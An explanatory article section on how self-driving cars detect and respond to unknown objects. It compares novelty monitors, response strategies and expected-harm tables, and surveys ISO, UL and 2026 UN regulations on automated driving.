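The monitor of image properties rejected altered images, as a novelty detector should, but these often included many that the model got right. In medium fog, it rejected 79% of the images, although the model was right about 74% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong about 39% of the images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use. Their test had only one class, runways, so it provides no direct evidence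 about unknown objects.

For known objects in fog or darkness, a better perception model may be more useful than a better alarm. Li and colleagues, who argued that novelty scores measure the wrong thing, advise engineers to decide first whether a system should cope with a change or merely detect it. A car should keep recognising pedestrians in the rain, but when it meets a new kind of vehicle, it needs to respond safely even if it can't label the vehicle correctly.

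### Five responses and their dangers

**Slowing down** is often the mildest response and gives the car more time for everything else. If a car takes half a second to react and then decelerates at 6 m/s², it stops in about 23 metres from 50 km/h but about 10 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing is dangerous when it happens too often or where other drivers do not expect it. With an alarm every ten seconds, the car would hardly get back up to speed before slowing again.

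**Widening the margin** means passing farther from the object. This adds little time to the trip, but a car 2 metres wide has only 75 centimetres on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. A larger shift takes it into the next lane, perhaps towards a cyclist. The car also has to predict which way the object will move. In Tempe, Uber's software planned to pass Herzberg on the side she was walking towards.

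**Assuming the worst plausible motion** lets the planner avoid forecasts based on the object's class. The planner treats every place the object could reach as occupied. An object that starts from rest and accelerates at a constant rate *a* could travel ½*at*² in *t* seconds. At 2 m/s², that is almost 8 metres in the 2.8 seconds the car above needs to stop from 50 km/h, but less than 4 metres in the 1.9 seconds it needs from 30 km/h. Slowing down therefore reduces the area the car must avoid. However, the car may find no permissible path through a busy street. If engineers assume a lower maximum acceleration to prevent this, an e-scooter may exceed it.

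Stopping to avoid a collision ahead can cause one behind. Suppose another car is following one second behind at 50 km/h and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the second will hit the first. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. A stopped car may also block an ambulance or a railway crossing. But trying to move somewhere safer can do more harm than staying put, as happened when the Cruise car tried to pull over.

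**Asking a remote operator** brings in human judgement, which can help with an object that no engineer anticipated, but it is too slow for an emergency. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene and respond, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres before the response arrives. The car must therefore slow or stop by itself first, and it needs a safe plan in case the connection fails. An operator who receives a hundred false alarms for each real one may also start approving requests without looking carefully.

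Some systems could also try to improve the prediction before choosing a response. Ferreira and colleagues suggest replacing an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with the broader label "vehicle", or examining part of the scene with a higher-resolution sensor. If the unfamiliar object is a delivery robot, a closer look might at least show that it has wheels and is moving.

### Choosing by expected harm

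A fixed novelty threshold triggers the same response wherever the car is and whatever is behind it. An alternative is to estimate how much harm each available action would cause on average and choose the lowest:

expected harm of an action = Σ P(possibility | evidence) × harm of that action if the possibility is true

Suppose the monitor flags an object ahead. The car's normal plan is safe if the alarm is false, but will probably lead to a collision if the alarm is real. The harm values below are invented and use arbitrary units.

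| Action | Harm if the alarm is real | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 100 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 20 |

If p is the probability that the object is unknown, the expected harm is 1,000p for carrying on, 100p + (1 − p) for slowing, and 10p + 20(1 − p) for braking hard. The next table uses the probabilities from the invented monitor whose errors are unrelated.

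| Flagged frames | p | Carry on | Slow down | Brake hard | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0.0005% | 0.005 | 1.0 | 20 | carry on |
| 1 of 1 | 0.94% | 9.4 | 1.9 | 20 | slow down |
| 2 of 2 | 47% | 474 | 48 | 15 | brake hard |
| 3 of 3 | 98.8% | 988 | 99 | 10 | brake hard |

Slowing is better than carrying on when p exceeds about 0.11%, and hard braking is better than slowing when p exceeds about 17%. An alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can therefore justify slowing. The car can slow at the first alarm and brake harder if more evidence arrives, whereas Uber's action suppression withheld braking for one second.

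The best action also depends on the surroundings. If a lorry is close behind, hard braking might cause a harm of 200 whether or not the alarm is real. Slowing gently would then be the best response even after three flags, because its expected harm is 99. A system with one fixed threshold for hard braking would get either this case or the previous one wrong.

Good estimates of the probabilities and harms are hard to obtain. If only one object in 100,000 were unknown, a flagged object would have a 0.095% probability of being unknown, and carrying on would be slightly better than slowing. A tenfold error in the assumed frequency of unknown objects can therefore change the decision, and nobody knows that frequency precisely. Setting the harm values requires weighing a guaranteed delay for many people against a small chance of injuring someone. These values can also change with repetition, since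 slowing once may do little harm but slowing every ten seconds could provoke dangerous overtaking.

A survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes work by Dreossi and colleagues showing that an obstacle detector's errors are dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. A method by Salay and colleagues rates how serious each misclassification would be for each driving action. Engineers could use such results to make a monitor most sensitive where an error would do the most harm. Ferreira and colleagues call this idea promising but found no runtime monitors that used it.

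Tests also have to include the vehicle's response to the alarm. In one approach from the survey, researchers replay the same simulated drives with and without a monitor to measure how many dangerous situations the monitor prevents and how often it interrupts safe driving. In another study, simulation revealed safety violations that tests on separate images had missed.

### What safety standards require

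The main standards for automated vehicles address unforeseen hazards mostly by specifying how a manufacturer should look for them and justify the remaining risk.

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to recognise a ladder. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example through varied simulations and long test drives. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

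The manufacturer sets the targets for this evidence. Suppose it accepts one dangerous error per million hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this target, the manufacturer would need about 3 million hours of driving without such an error, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The result would apply only to the roads and software tested, and a new kind of vehicle could appear the following year.

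UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must cover unknown hazards and include a plan for detecting wrong assumptions once the vehicle is in service. The standard does not set pass-or-fail performance levels.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar ideas to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, the safety requirements for a model and monitoring after release. Developers can use novelty detection as one of their safeguards, but they have to define and justify how well it must work.

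### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations consist of two texts because countries belong to different treaties on vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185.

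Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date.

The draft global regulation requires an automated driving system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This broad duty does not depend on a list of classes, so it should cover a fallen ladder as well as a car. But it does not specify how far away the system must detect the ladder or how often it may fail.

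According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under a proposed text for GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, that driver is a "general concept" and manufacturers would explain how they apply it, so they could use different methods to show that they meet the standard.

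Individual countries could set more detailed requirements. China's representative told the UN forum's working party that the country's regulation builds on the global draft and adds provisions. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026, GlobalAutoRegs reports, but that guidance is voluntary.

None of these standards or UN rules sets a measurable requirement for detecting unknown objects, such as a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms. Consumer tests do use numerical scores, but mainly for a fixed set of dummies. One reason no such requirement exists is that no test can include a representative sample of things that do not exist yet. If a car detected all 59 unknown objects chosen at random from a collection, a regulator could be 95% confident that its detection rate for that collection was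 at least 95%, but would learn little about its detection rate for a different collection.

A regulator could still require a minimum score on undisclosed objects that it replaces regularly, together with a limit on unnecessary braking.
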